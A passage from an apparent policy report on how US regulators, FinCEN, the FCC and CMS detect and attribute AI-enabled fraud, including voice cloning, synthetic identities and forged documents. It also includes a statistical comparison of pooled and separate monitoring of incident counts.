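A hospital falls somewhere between these cases. Its staff can describe the wrong dose, the patient and how a doctor was using the note-writing tool. Its technical staff can probably find the tool's version, but only the supplier may know which general-purpose model the tool contains. The template allows follow-up reports under the same incident number, so the hospital could file promptly and the supplier could add the model's name and version a week later.

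Most victims of fraud could give the date and the loss, and describe what they saw or heard. They could often add a phone number, a web address or the details of the account that received the money, all of which may help police. Few could say whether a voice was synthetic, and almost none could name the model. A form for victims would work better if it asked them to keep the recording or the messages, and left an investigator to determine whether AI was used.

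For faults in products, regulators could gain a lot by adding a field to their incident forms for the supplier of any AI component, with optional fields for the model and version. A bank can usually name its supplier on the first day. The regulator can then ask the supplier which model it uses and whether other customers have reported the same problem. The change to the forms would be small, but regulators would also need a power or an agreement that requires the supplier to answer.

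For forgeries, the document itself may be the best lead. Banks must keep a suspicious activity report's supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN on request. If a developer could recognise its own model's output, FinCEN might collect a sample of payslips from lenders and have the developer test them.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found explicit measures for tracing outputs back to their source at only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The review did not cover everything the companies do. Google, for example, puts invisible watermarks in images that its models generate. A forger may be able to weaken or remove such a watermark, and an image from a downloaded model may never have had one. A match would still be strong evidence of where a payslip came from, but without one, the stolen payroll file and several other explanations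 would remain possible.

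## Voice cloning fraud as each agency sees it

Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. Fraud by voice cloning is harder to trace than fraud with a forged payslip, because a lender can keep the payslip and have it tested, while a phone call usually leaves nothing to test. A voice generator is narrower than a general-purpose model because it does only one kind of task. But audiobook publishers, call centres and fraudsters can all use the same generator, so the harm it causes can also end up in the records of several agencies.

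### One call from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a scammer finds a public video of a young woman named Dana talking about her new job. That afternoon, her father gets a call in what sounds like her voice. The caller says she caused a car accident and needs $9,000 for bail, and her father sends the money.

Nobody reports that the voice was copied. Dana doesn't know about it, and the video site has lost no data, so it has no breach to report. A privacy regulator might receive a breach notice if the swindler had stolen the recording from a company, such as a clinic that records its calls. Even then, the notice would describe the missing files but probably not why the swindler wanted them.

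The swindler uploads the clip to a voice-generation service. The service's records may include the clip, the words it generated, the account details and a payment card. No other organisation has such direct evidence that the tool was used, but the service would not normally report to a regulator at this point. California's reporting law covers only far more serious harm, and only developers of models much larger than a typical voice generator. If the swindler runs a downloaded model on a laptop, no company has any record.

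If the father complains to the FCC, the industry's tracing group may be able to trace the call to its source, but not to the tool that made the voice. If the call came through a messaging app, there may be no chain of telephone companies to follow.

The father's bank sees a long-standing customer use his own phone to pay someone new. It may ask what the payment is for, but the caller may have told him what to answer. That evening he reaches the real Dana and learns that the call was fake. He can now complain to the FTC about the scam, to the FBI about the crime, to the FCC about the call, and to the CFPB if his bank refuses a refund. His complaints will mention AI only if he suspects it, and if he thinks an actress imitated his daughter, he will write that instead.

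The bank that receives the $9,000 sees a month-old account send the money to a cryptocurrency exchange within an hour. It may file a suspicious activity report about the account holder, but it has no reason to mention a voice. If the father's bank also files a report, FinCEN will have two on the same payment. An analyst could connect them by the account number, but a search for FinCEN's deepfake term would find at most the report from the father's bank.

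### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's, urging them to save their votes for November. In this case investigators had a recording and reconstructed almost the whole chain behind the call.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. At 8:57 a.m. the day before they went out, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, who sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. The next evening, a broadcasting company placed 9,581 calls. The caller ID showed a number connected to the treasurer of a group campaigning for Biden.

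The treasurer complained to the New Hampshire attorney general's office at 9:11 the next morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake. State officials therefore knew about the fraud within a day, but still had to find out who made the calls and how.

The FCC worked with the state, the Justice Department, a task force of 51 attorneys general and the industry's tracing group. By 31 January they had traced some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the first telephone company to carry them, and to Life Corp., which had passed them to Lingo. On 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life replied to a subpoena and identified Kramer as the client of its sister company, the broadcaster. FCC and state investigators interviewed Kramer together on 29 February.

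Outsiders identified the voice tool much sooner. On 22 January the attorney general's office gave the recording to Bloomberg News, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...* (2024). Reporters ran it through a detector from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. The detector gave only a 2% chance that the recording was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs.

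Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, removed noise and silence from the audio and divided it into 155 quarter-second segments. It compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems and concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' own detector returned an 84% match on Pindrop's cleaned-up copy. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics professor, also concluded that ElevenLabs was the likely source. Pindrop found more signs of synthesis in phrases that Biden was unlikely to have said, such as "press two now", than in the familiar "What a bunch of malarkey".

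Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) reported the finding on 26 January, five days after the calls. By then ElevenLabs had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter. It was unclear whether the company had given the user's payment details to New Hampshire. In late February the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News about making the recording with ElevenLabs.

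When the FCC later named the tool in its order, it cited Pindrop's analysis and the NBC story. It had little legal need to identify the tool because it fined Kramer for the false caller ID, an offence that the FCC said "is not dependent on the content of the call". An agency can therefore investigate a case well and still have no reason to find out which model produced the voice.

The penalties took longer. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May and imposed it in September. Lingo agreed in August to pay $1 million, half what the FCC first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. New Hampshire brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

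Five days is fast, but this case was unusually easy to investigate. Every call carried the same message, and voicemail systems kept copies. The voice belonged to a president whose staff could deny the message at once, and the false number belonged to someone who complained the next morning. Dana's father has no recording, and a national newsroom is unlikely to send his case to an audio laboratory. The 2% result should also concern regulators, because the developer's own detector missed the voice on an ordinary phone recording.

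### What the FCC's ruling changed

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the robocall, the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover voices made with AI. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before making such calls. The ruling removed a possible defence and gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for lawsuits.

The FCC had started work on the issue before the robocall, which may have hurried the decision. It opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, and a few days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general urged it to interpret the law this way.

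The ruling applies to the people who make the calls. It doesn't require a voice-generation service to report misuse or a telephone company to look for cloned voices. It made some callers easier to punish, but gave the FCC no new information about which tools they use.

### Recordings of Medicare patients giving consent

Fraudsters can also use synthetic voices without calling anyone. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against five people in Illinois over $703 million in allegedly false claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Prosecutors allege that the defendants obtained patients' Medicare numbers through theft and deceptive marketing, then used AI to make fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products.

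The department alleges that the defendants sold the recordings and patient data to laboratories and equipment suppliers, which billed for things the patients had not asked for. It says Medicare and the private insurers that run Medicare plans paid about $418 million.

The announcement did not make clear whether the voices resembled the real patients' voices. They may not have needed to, since an auditor would rarely know how a patient sounds. The recordings would have served as evidence of consent if anyone questioned a claim.

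The FBI and the health department's inspector general helped lead the nationwide operation that included this case. The announcement did not identify which agency first noticed the recordings or how investigators learned that they were fake. The first clue may have come from billing data, because the Justice Department's health care fraud unit routinely searches claims for unusual patterns. But a claim lists a patient, a supplier, a product and a price, so it would look the same whether the supplier had a genuine recording, a synthetic one or none.

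A patient might notice an unfamiliar knee brace on a Medicare statement and report it without knowing that a recording existed. The FCC would have no suspicious call to trace, and the FDA would have no faulty device to investigate. Officials could detect the false billing and stop the payments without learning that AI was used.

### The $129 million executive-impersonation case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men accused of impersonating company executives and lawyers. The prosecutors allege that the scheme took more than $129 million between 2024 and 2026. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested the men between June and September 2026, and the United States was seeking their extradition. The men are presumed innocent.

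According to *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. Someone then used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call.

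The supposed executive sent the employee to a supposed lawyer at a large law firm, also impersonated by the group, who gave the payment instructions. Prosecutors say one defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with wording meant to stop employees from discussing the deal with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The money went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted it into cryptocurrency.

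Prosecutors listed the losses of six victims, which add up to about $31.9 million, or a quarter of the alleged total. The last column shows who oversees each victim's main business.

| Victim | Alleged loss | Main oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital system in Missouri | $4.8 million | State and federal health agencies |
| Bank in Rhode Island | $2.7 million | Bank supervisors |
| Hospital system in California | $3.0 million | State and federal health agencies |
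| Financial technology company in the UK | $11.6 million | British financial regulators |
| Mutual fund company in Massachusetts | $4.6 million | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Pet food company in Florida | $5.2 million | FDA and state agriculture officials |

The FDA regulates what goes into pet food and has no reason to collect reports of payments stolen from a manufacturer. The hospitals would have little reason to report to health agencies if no patient data was involved. But all the money passed through banks, so FinCEN and the FBI were more likely to receive related reports than most of the victims' regulators. Prosecutors eventually treated the losses as one scheme. It is unclear from the public accounts who first connected the losses, or when.

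At least one company had caught an attempt early. Edelson (2026) reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer in October 2024, but the firm's operations department stopped it. The first arrest came 20 months later. Whether FinCEN heard about the attempt may have depended on the type of firm. Brokers and mutual funds had to report suspicious transactions in 2024, including attempted ones, but investment advisers had no general duty to do so.

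### "Super intelligence" in the records

The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" in its headline and opening paragraph, where it abbreviates the term to "SI". Bot Mutiny reported that the release does not name the tools and never uses "artificial intelligence". A search of the department's press releases for "artificial intelligence" could therefore miss this case.

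President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that an existing federal law gives "artificial intelligence". Prosecutors' use of "super intelligence" therefore does not mean they think the defendants had a machine more intelligent than people.

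A week later the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term in public communications and official records, and in court filings "when appropriate". Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the instruction applied to the greatest extent the law allowed.

This affects counts of AI crime as well as searches for single cases. The 2025 announcement of the Medicare charges used the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase finds the Illinois case but not the New York one. A researcher who counted releases containing the phrase each month might see the number fall after September 2026 even if prosecutors were bringing more cases.

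Adding "SI" to the search helps, but those letters have many other meanings, and the spelling of the new term varies. McClallen's (2026) headline, *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*, spells it as one word, while the department uses two. Giella found "AI" and "Super Intelligence" together on State Department and Energy Department pages, and California has told its agencies to keep the old term.

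A more reliable search would combine all these names with words for the method, such as "deepfake", "voice" and "impersonate". FinCEN's search term for banks should still work after the change because it contains "deepfake" and not "AI". The FBI's label for complaints that mention AI may need more care, because victims will probably keep writing "AI" and analysts will have to treat both names as equivalent.

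### Warnings from separate agencies

Federal agencies have warned about cloned voices for years. The table lists the main warnings and related actions from the FBI and the agencies that oversee consumer protection, telephone networks, finance and health.

| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | FTC | Held a public workshop on voice cloning |
| March 2023 | FTC | Warned the public about cloned voices of relatives in fake emergencies |
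| September 2023 | National Security Agency, FBI and CISA | Published joint advice on deepfakes, including impersonation of executives |
| November 2023 | FCC | Opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls |
| February 2024 | FCC | Ruled that limits on artificial voices cover AI |
| April 2024 | Health department | Warned that attackers might use AI voices to deceive hospital IT help desks |
| May 2024 | FBI's San Francisco office | Warned people and businesses about voice and video cloning |
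| November 2024 | FinCEN | Warned financial institutions about deepfakes and gave them a search term |
| December 2024 | FBI's complaint centre | Warned the public about AI in fraud and suggested a secret family word |
| May 2025 | FBI | Warned about AI voice messages that impersonated senior US officials |

The agencies seem to have acted mostly independently, roughly one after another. Each described the danger in its own field. The FTC wrote about families, the FCC about telephone calls, the health department about hospital help desks, and FinCEN about financial institutions. The joint advice of September 2023 is a partial exception, but none of the sector regulators signed it.

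FinCEN's alert is the best evidence of a common cause that agencies dealt with separately. FinCEN reported that financial institutions had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. The FTC had warned the public about cloned voices in March 2023, 20 months before FinCEN alerted banks. The reports to FinCEN also covered other deepfakes, including forged identity documents, so the two agencies were not watching exactly the same thing.

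Publication dates are an imperfect guide to what agencies knew, since officials may have exchanged warnings privately. Fraud may also have reached families before banks, and a hospital help desk needs different advice from a grandparent. Still, a joint response to a shared cause would probably have included a combined count of complaints or a common collection of recordings, and none of these warnings offered either. Federal and state officials cooperated much more closely on the Biden robocall, when they were looking for a particular caller.

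The FTC deserves some credit for anticipating the problem, since it held its workshop three years before its public alert. The warnings were weaker on attribution, because they described a technique without tracing the rise to a particular model. ElevenLabs had opened its voice generator to the public in January 2023, two months before the FTC's alert, so a jump in capability is one plausible explanation. But other companies offered similar tools, and news coverage may have led more victims to suspect AI. The agencies could have tried to separate these explanations by comparing complaints about callers who sounded familiar from before and after early 2023, including complaints that did not mention AI.

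## Synthetic identities as each agency sees them

FinCEN (2024) defines a synthetic identity as a mix of real and fake personal details that someone uses to fabricate a person or entity and pass identity checks. The real part is often a Social Security number, which US lenders and government agencies use to tell people apart. The fraudster may invent the name, birth date and photograph. Unlike a cloned voice, a synthetic identity does not imitate a real person who can eventually expose the fake.

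In ordinary identity theft, a criminal impersonates one real person, who may notice a strange charge and complain. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) describes an identity built from one man's licence number, a woman's bank account number and a child's Social Security number. A lender writes to the invented person at an address the fraudster chose, so the three real people may never hear about the debt.

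The Boston Fed disagrees with people who call synthetic identity fraud a victimless crime. Thieves steal children's Social Security numbers because nobody is likely to notice for years, and a child can reach adulthood with a damaged credit record. Thieves also exploit older people's good credit scores. Businesses pass their losses on to customers.

According to the Richmond Fed, FTC studies found that only around 5% of fraud victims complain to the FTC or the Better Business Bureau. The share is probably lower for synthetic identity fraud, since many victims do not know it has happened.

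### What image generators changed

Criminals were inventing borrowers long before they had image generators. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) discussed how to detect these synthetic identities and noted that differing definitions made the losses hard to measure.

Image generators made it cheaper to fake evidence for a synthetic identity. They can produce a face that belongs to nobody and realistic pictures of matching documents. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* mentions driving licences, payslips, bank statements and phone bills. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* adds that the tools are often free or cheap, require less expertise and let criminals apply to many institutions at once.

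A picture of a licence that satisfies a bank may also satisfy a phone company or a benefits office. If AI tools get better at faking such pictures, every organisation that accepts them as proof of identity is exposed.

### One invented person in four sets of records

In a hypothetical case, hackers copy files from a children's clinic in February, including the Social Security number of an eight-year-old named Owen. In April, someone who bought the data invents a 29-year-old named Laura Benn, gives her Owen's number and takes out a phone contract in her name.

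In May, Laura uses an AI-generated picture of a licence to open a bank account online, and she later gets a credit card. In November she enrols in subsidised health insurance through the federal marketplace, run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The following summer she stops paying her card bill and vanishes, owing $14,000.

| Stage | What the organisation holds | What a regulator receives | Possible link |
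|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at the clinic | Patients' names and Social Security numbers | The health department learns the type of breach and the number of patients | Owen's number, but only in the clinic's files |
| Phone contract | Laura's name, address and phone number, and perhaps Owen's number | Nothing, because nobody complains | The phone number and address |
| Bank account and card | Laura's details, the licence picture and technical traces of her device | FinCEN gets a suspicious activity report if the bank suspects a crime | Owen's number, the phone number, the photograph and the device |
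| Health insurance | Laura's details and stated income | CMS holds the application itself | Owen's number and the address |

Owen's Social Security number is the best link, but the health department's breach notice would not contain it. An investigator could start from the bank's records and find the phone contract through the phone number. But the bank has no reason to call an investigator while Laura pays her bills.

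The Social Security Administration is best placed to notice the problem, because its records show that the number belongs to a child. The marketplace compares applicants' details with those records and asks for documents when they don't match. That request concerns Laura's eligibility for insurance, so her bank would not normally hear about it.

Lenders can also check a name, birth date and number against the Social Security Administration's records through an electronic service, if the applicant consents. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) cites an earlier GAO audit that called for action to help this service succeed. This check could have exposed Laura in May, no matter how good the picture of her licence was. Without it, Owen may not learn of her until he applies for credit as an adult.

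### FinCEN's alert

On 13 November 2024, FinCEN published an alert about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake pictures, video, audio and text made with AI. The alert is probably the best example of a sector regulator noticing a capability that affects many fields.

FinCEN received a growing number of reports from financial institutions in 2023 and 2024 that described suspected deepfakes. In many of the schemes, criminals altered genuine images or generated new ones for driving licences and passports. Some combined the images with stolen or invented details to create synthetic identities.

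Some of these criminals had opened accounts, which they used to receive and launder money from other crimes. FinCEN listed these crimes as cheque, credit card, loan and unemployment benefit fraud, and scams that trick customers into authorising a payment. The alert also covered calls in which criminals used cloned voices to impersonate relatives or executives.

Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they re-examined the documents used to open an account. A search for the customer's photograph might find the same face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. In other cases a bank noticed odd payments first and then looked more closely at the customer's identity. FinCEN therefore learned mainly about forgeries that someone had a reason to check twice, and its figures would not include a good forgery on an account with no unusual activity.

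FinCEN gave banks nine warning signs and cautioned that no single one proves fraud:

- The customer's photograph looks altered or does not fit other details, such as the customer's age.
- The customer's identity documents contradict each other.
- The customer uses a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check, or tries to change the method of communication because of suspicious technical trouble.
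- The customer refuses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.
- The photograph matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
- Deepfake-detection software flags the photograph or video.
- Detection software flags possible AI-written text in the customer's profile or answers.
- The customer's location or device does not fit the identity documents.
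- A new or little-used account makes rapid payments, sends large sums to risky recipients such as gambling sites, or has many reversed or rejected payments.

Only three of the nine signs refer to AI or deepfakes. A bank can act on the other six without knowing how the customer produced the document, which supports the argument that sector regulators can often stop a harm without identifying the tool.

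FinCEN also asked institutions to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the field for notes to FinCEN and in the narrative, along with any terms for the underlying crime. An analyst can then use one search to find a forged licence reported by a credit union and a faked executive reported by a large bank. But the request went only to financial institutions, so a phone company or benefits office that found the same forged licence would have no reason to use the term.

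### From the first rise to a common label

FinCEN did not say in which month of 2023 the reports began to rise, so the common label came about 11 to 22 months later.

The forgeries must have started before banks reported them. If a bank accepts a false licence in March, re-examines it in August and files a report in September, FinCEN first learns of the forgery six months after the criminal used it.

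FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of reports that use the term. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* lists the alert among the bureau's publications and gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, but it has no figure for deepfakes. The same review counts more than 65,480 reports that cite a legal provision on information sharing between banks, so FinCEN can count reports by their wording.

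FinCEN has also published a full study of another kind of fraud, cryptocurrency investment scams, in which criminals befriend victims and persuade them to invest. It alerted banks to these scams in September 2023 and announced the study almost three years later, on 3 September 2026 (FinCEN, 2026). Greig (2026), in *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, reported that the study covered more than 33,000 reports from about 1,300 institutions, with about $12.7 billion stolen. On the same timetable, a study of the deepfake reports would appear in late 2027.

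FinCEN may have internal figures and share some of them with other agencies, but organizations without access to its data cannot tell whether the rise it saw in 2023 and 2024 has continued.

### Losses that lenders record as bad debt

When Laura stops paying, her bank sees a customer who has defaulted and does not answer the phone, as many real customers do. The Federal Reserve notes that lenders may classify synthetic identity cases as credit losses or as first-party fraud, in which real customers deceive a lender about themselves or their intentions. Either way, the loss appears in the bank's accounts, but nobody records that the customer was invented.

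This can hide a large rise in fraud. Suppose a lender has 1,000 defaults in a year. Invented borrowers account for 50 of them, and staff recognise ten of those. The next year, AI helps criminals double the number of invented borrowers to 100, while more convincing fake documents cut the share that staff recognise from 20% to 10%. The lender again records ten cases. Its total defaults rise by 5%, to 1,050, which a slightly weaker economy could explain.

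The clearest public estimate of the synthetic identity losses that lenders book as credit losses is a decade old. The Federal Reserve reported a consultancy's estimate that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of their credit losses.

Later estimates differ so much that they probably measure different things. The Boston Fed cites losses of more than $35 billion in 2023, based on a figure from the anti-fraud platform FiVerity. The Richmond Fed gives $30 billion for the same year, also from private fraud-detection firms. CFO Dive reports a much lower series of estimates from Datos Insights and Mitek, a company that sells identity checks, but that series covers only unsecured credit (loans without collateral, such as credit cards).

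| Year | Estimated US loss | What it covers | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6 billion | Cost to lenders | Auriemma Group |
| 2020 | $1.8 billion | Unsecured credit | Datos Insights and Mitek |
| 2023 | $30 billion | Synthetic identity fraud | Private fraud-detection firms |
| 2023 | More than $35 billion | Synthetic identity fraud | FiVerity |
| 2025 | $2.94 billion | Unsecured credit | Datos Insights and Mitek |
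| 2026 (projected) | More than $3.1 billion | Unsecured credit | Datos Insights and Mitek |

Losses appear to have grown about sixfold if the 2016 figure is compared with the one for 2023, but to have halved if it is compared with the one for 2025. Even the one consistent series is hard to interpret, because its growth from 2020 to 2025 works out at about 10% a year, while Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives the study's baseline growth as roughly 16% a year.

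Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) draws on a late-2025 risk survey of 403 institutions, nearly all of them banks and credit unions. Thirteen per cent said the impact of synthetic identity accounts was increasing, 29% that it was persistent and 11% that it was declining. The other 47% saw no impact, did not know or said the question did not apply.

The published chart combines those last three answers, so it doesn't distinguish a bank with no invented customers from one that cannot recognise them. The share of respondents who called the problem persistent or increasing rose three points from the previous year. That is within the survey's six-point margin of error, but the share had also risen the year before.

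These results seem inconsistent with the eightfold global rise in synthetic identity fraud between 2024 and 2025 that the Federal Reserve quotes from another report. Both could be accurate if most of the extra attempts failed or happened outside the United States, or if many banks had not noticed the rise.

The survey answers about mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money, suggest that institutions often discover these accounts late. About half of the institutions said they find them when they suffer a loss, and 53% said they find them when another institution alerts them. Institutions could choose several answers, so these figures don't measure the share of accounts found in each way. Most mule accounts also belong to real people, and 69% of institutions either had not seen one with a synthetic identity or did not know whether they had.

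### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

Auditors can make up for the lack of complaints by inventing people. GAO created 20 fictitious identities to apply for subsidised insurance through the federal marketplace. The subsidy is a tax credit that the government can pay directly to the insurer.

In October 2024, four of the applicants submitted Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved all four, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month. For 2025, it initially approved 19 of the 20 applicants, and 18 still had coverage that September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

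Two of the four applicants in 2024 applied on the marketplace's website and failed its first identity check, which asks questions based on a person's credit report. They passed after GAO sent false documents. The other two applied through insurance brokers, who persuaded the marketplace's call centre to accept the invalid numbers. In one case, the marketplace said it had confirmed an applicant's income from documents that GAO had never sent.

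GAO does not describe using AI in these tests. It made its counterfeits with publicly available hardware, software and materials, and its results were similar to those from tests for 2014 to 2016, before modern image generators existed. The tests are evidence of weak checks, but they do not measure how much AI has helped fraudsters. Twenty applicants are too few to estimate how common such fraud is.

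GAO also searched the marketplace's records for signs of misuse. More than 29,000 Social Security numbers each had over a year's worth of subsidised coverage in 2023 alone. One number appeared on more than 125 policies, totalling over 71 years of coverage. Identity theft, synthetic identities and typing errors could all produce this pattern. CMS told GAO that it allows a number to be reused so that its real owner can still enrol after a theft or an error.

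In a comparison with the Social Security Administration's death records, more than 19,000 numbers matched a dead person's number but not that person's name or date of birth. GAO said these could be synthetic identities. An agency can therefore find possible synthetic identities without receiving a complaint by comparing its files with another agency's.

Fraud is much easier to count when it affects real people, because they can complain. CMS received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024 from consumers who said that someone had enrolled them or changed their plan without consent. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that complaints tied to confirmed cases grew more than fourfold from 2023 through 2025. GAO's 20 applicants filed no complaints, and Laura Benn would not file one either.

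### Several rises in the same years

The number of overused Social Security numbers in the marketplace more than doubled, to nearly 66,000 in 2024. FinCEN saw more reports of deepfakes over the same two years, but GAO's evidence suggests at least one cause for the rise in overused numbers other than image generators. Brokers earn commission on enrolments, and prosecutors have charged some people with falsifying applications.

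CMS could test the explanation with its own records. If overused numbers rose just as fast among applicants who never had to send a document, forged pictures were not the main cause. If the rise was concentrated among applicants who sent pictures of documents, AI would be a more likely cause, and investigators could examine the images.

The rise FinCEN reported also has other possible explanations. The Boston Fed describes how fraudsters used synthetic identities to claim emergency benefits during the pandemic, then turned to opening bank accounts when that money ran out. News coverage of deepfakes may also have made banks quicker to suspect them. FinCEN's reports are strong evidence that criminals were using AI, but weaker evidence of how much extra fraud it caused.

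FinCEN attributed the schemes to a technique and named no model or product. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) is similarly general, listing fraudulent identities among the things criminals make with AI tools. If a photograph matches one in an online gallery, investigators could ask the gallery's operator which generator made it. The match would identify the source of one face but would not explain the rise in reports.

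There is little sign that anyone warned FinCEN before the reports began to rise. In its alert, FinCEN credited financial institutions' reports, public sources, law enforcement and other agencies, but did not mention developers. It also cited earlier federal advice on deepfakes, including a joint publication from September 2023, when the rise may already have begun. A developer could have tested before release whether its model drew convincing licences, then told FinCEN the result.

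CMS had a different kind of warning in 2016, when GAO found that nearly all the fictitious applicants it had created kept their coverage after sending false documents or none at all. Fixing that weakness did not require foreseeing image generators, and would have left the marketplace better prepared for them.

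## When pooled counts reveal a rise that separate counts miss

If several agencies each receive a few more reports than usual, adding the reports together can make the rise easier to see. How much this helps depends on how evenly the extra reports are spread across agencies and on what else affects the counts. The figures in the next two subsections come from an invented example, except where a study is named.

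### A small rise at four regulators

Suppose four regulators each receive an average of 100 relevant reports a month, and the counts vary independently and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events. The standard deviation of each count, its typical distance from the average, is then the square root of the average. That is 10 reports, so a month with 110 is unremarkable for any one regulator.

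Each regulator needs a threshold for investigating that is high enough to exclude most chance variation but low enough to catch real rises. For a fair comparison, separate and pooled monitoring should have the same overall chance of a false alarm, here about 1% in a month when nothing has changed.

Four regulators working separately have four chances to raise a false alarm, so to keep the overall chance at 1%, each can accept only about 0.25%. Each regulator's threshold is therefore 2.8 standard deviations above the average, at about 128 reports. The pooled count averages 400, with a standard deviation of 20. With only one count to watch, the chance of a false alarm on that count can be the full 1%, so the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, at about 446 reports.

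Now a new tool adds 15 reports a month to each regulator's count. Each count then averages 115 and has about an 11% chance of passing its threshold. The chance that all four stay below their thresholds is 0.888⁴, or 62%, so at least one passes about 38% of the time. The pooled count averages 460 and passes its threshold about 74% of the time.

Pooling helps here because it makes the rise four times as large, from 15 reports to 60, but only doubles the random variation, from 10 to 20. If the rise continues, the average wait for an alarm is about 2.6 months with separate counts and 1.4 months with the pooled count.

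These calculations approximate the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. Exact calculations lower the 38% to 36% and the 74% to 73%.

### A large rise at one regulator

Separate counts work better if the tool affects only one field. Suppose it adds 40 reports a month to one regulator's count and none to the others. That regulator now averages 140, above its threshold of 128, and catches the rise about 84% of the time. The pooled count averages 440, which is still below its threshold, so it reveals the rise only about 38% of the time.

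| Extra reports each month | Chance of an alarm from separate counts | Chance of an alarm from the pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 at each of four regulators | 38% | 74% |
| 40 at one regulator | 84% | 38% |

A hub could watch both the pooled count and the separate ones. If it split the 1% false-alarm rate equally between the two kinds, the thresholds would rise only to about 452 for the pooled count and 130 for each separate count. The hub would still detect the widespread rise about 65% of the time, and the affected regulator would detect the concentrated one about 80% of the time. A hub that kept only the total would lose the ability to detect the concentrated rise and gain very little.

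*Optimizing Use of Multistream Influenza Sentinel Surveillance Data* tested a similar choice on reports of influenza-like illness in Hong Kong from 1998 to 2007. The researchers divided the reports into eight geographic streams and raised an alarm when two or three streams rose at once. This method detected the start of peak influenza activity better and sooner than monitoring the combined total did.

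In the invented example, a similar rule would do worse than the total. An alarm that went off when any two regulators received more than about 117 reports would catch the widespread rise about 55% of the time. But the example spreads the extra reports evenly, which favors a simple total, and reports from real outbreaks are seldom spread so evenly.

Combining different kinds of evidence can also help. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* simulated influenza in rural China and compared clinic visits, purchases of over-the-counter medicine and school absences. Combined sources detected more outbreaks than single ones, especially when the false-alarm rate was above 10%. An agency that can investigate only a few alarms might therefore gain less from combining sources.

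### When all the counts rise together

The example assumed that the regulators' counts vary independently. In practice, holidays, economic conditions and news coverage can affect all of them at once. Statisticians measure how closely two counts move together with a correlation, which is 0 for counts with no linear relationship and 1 for counts that rise and fall exactly together.

If the counts from each pair of regulators have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the pooled count grows from 20 to about 28. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires a threshold of 464, which is above the new average of 460. The chance of catching the widespread rise falls from 74% to about 44%. With separate counts, the chance also falls, to about a third, so pooling still helps, but by much less.

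Adding regulators cannot fully solve this. With the same correlation, the pooled rise could not exceed about 2.7 standard deviations however many regulators joined, which is less than the 3 reached by four regulators with independent counts.

*Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a study of animal health data, notes that people who monitor several series in parallel often assume the series are independent. A hub that wrongly assumed this would set its threshold too low and raise too many false alarms.

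News coverage is a harder problem. Suppose a television report about AI fraud persuaded more victims to complain, raising every regulator's count by 15% while the amount of fraud stayed the same. The pooled count would trigger an alarm 74% of the time, as often as it does for the new tool.

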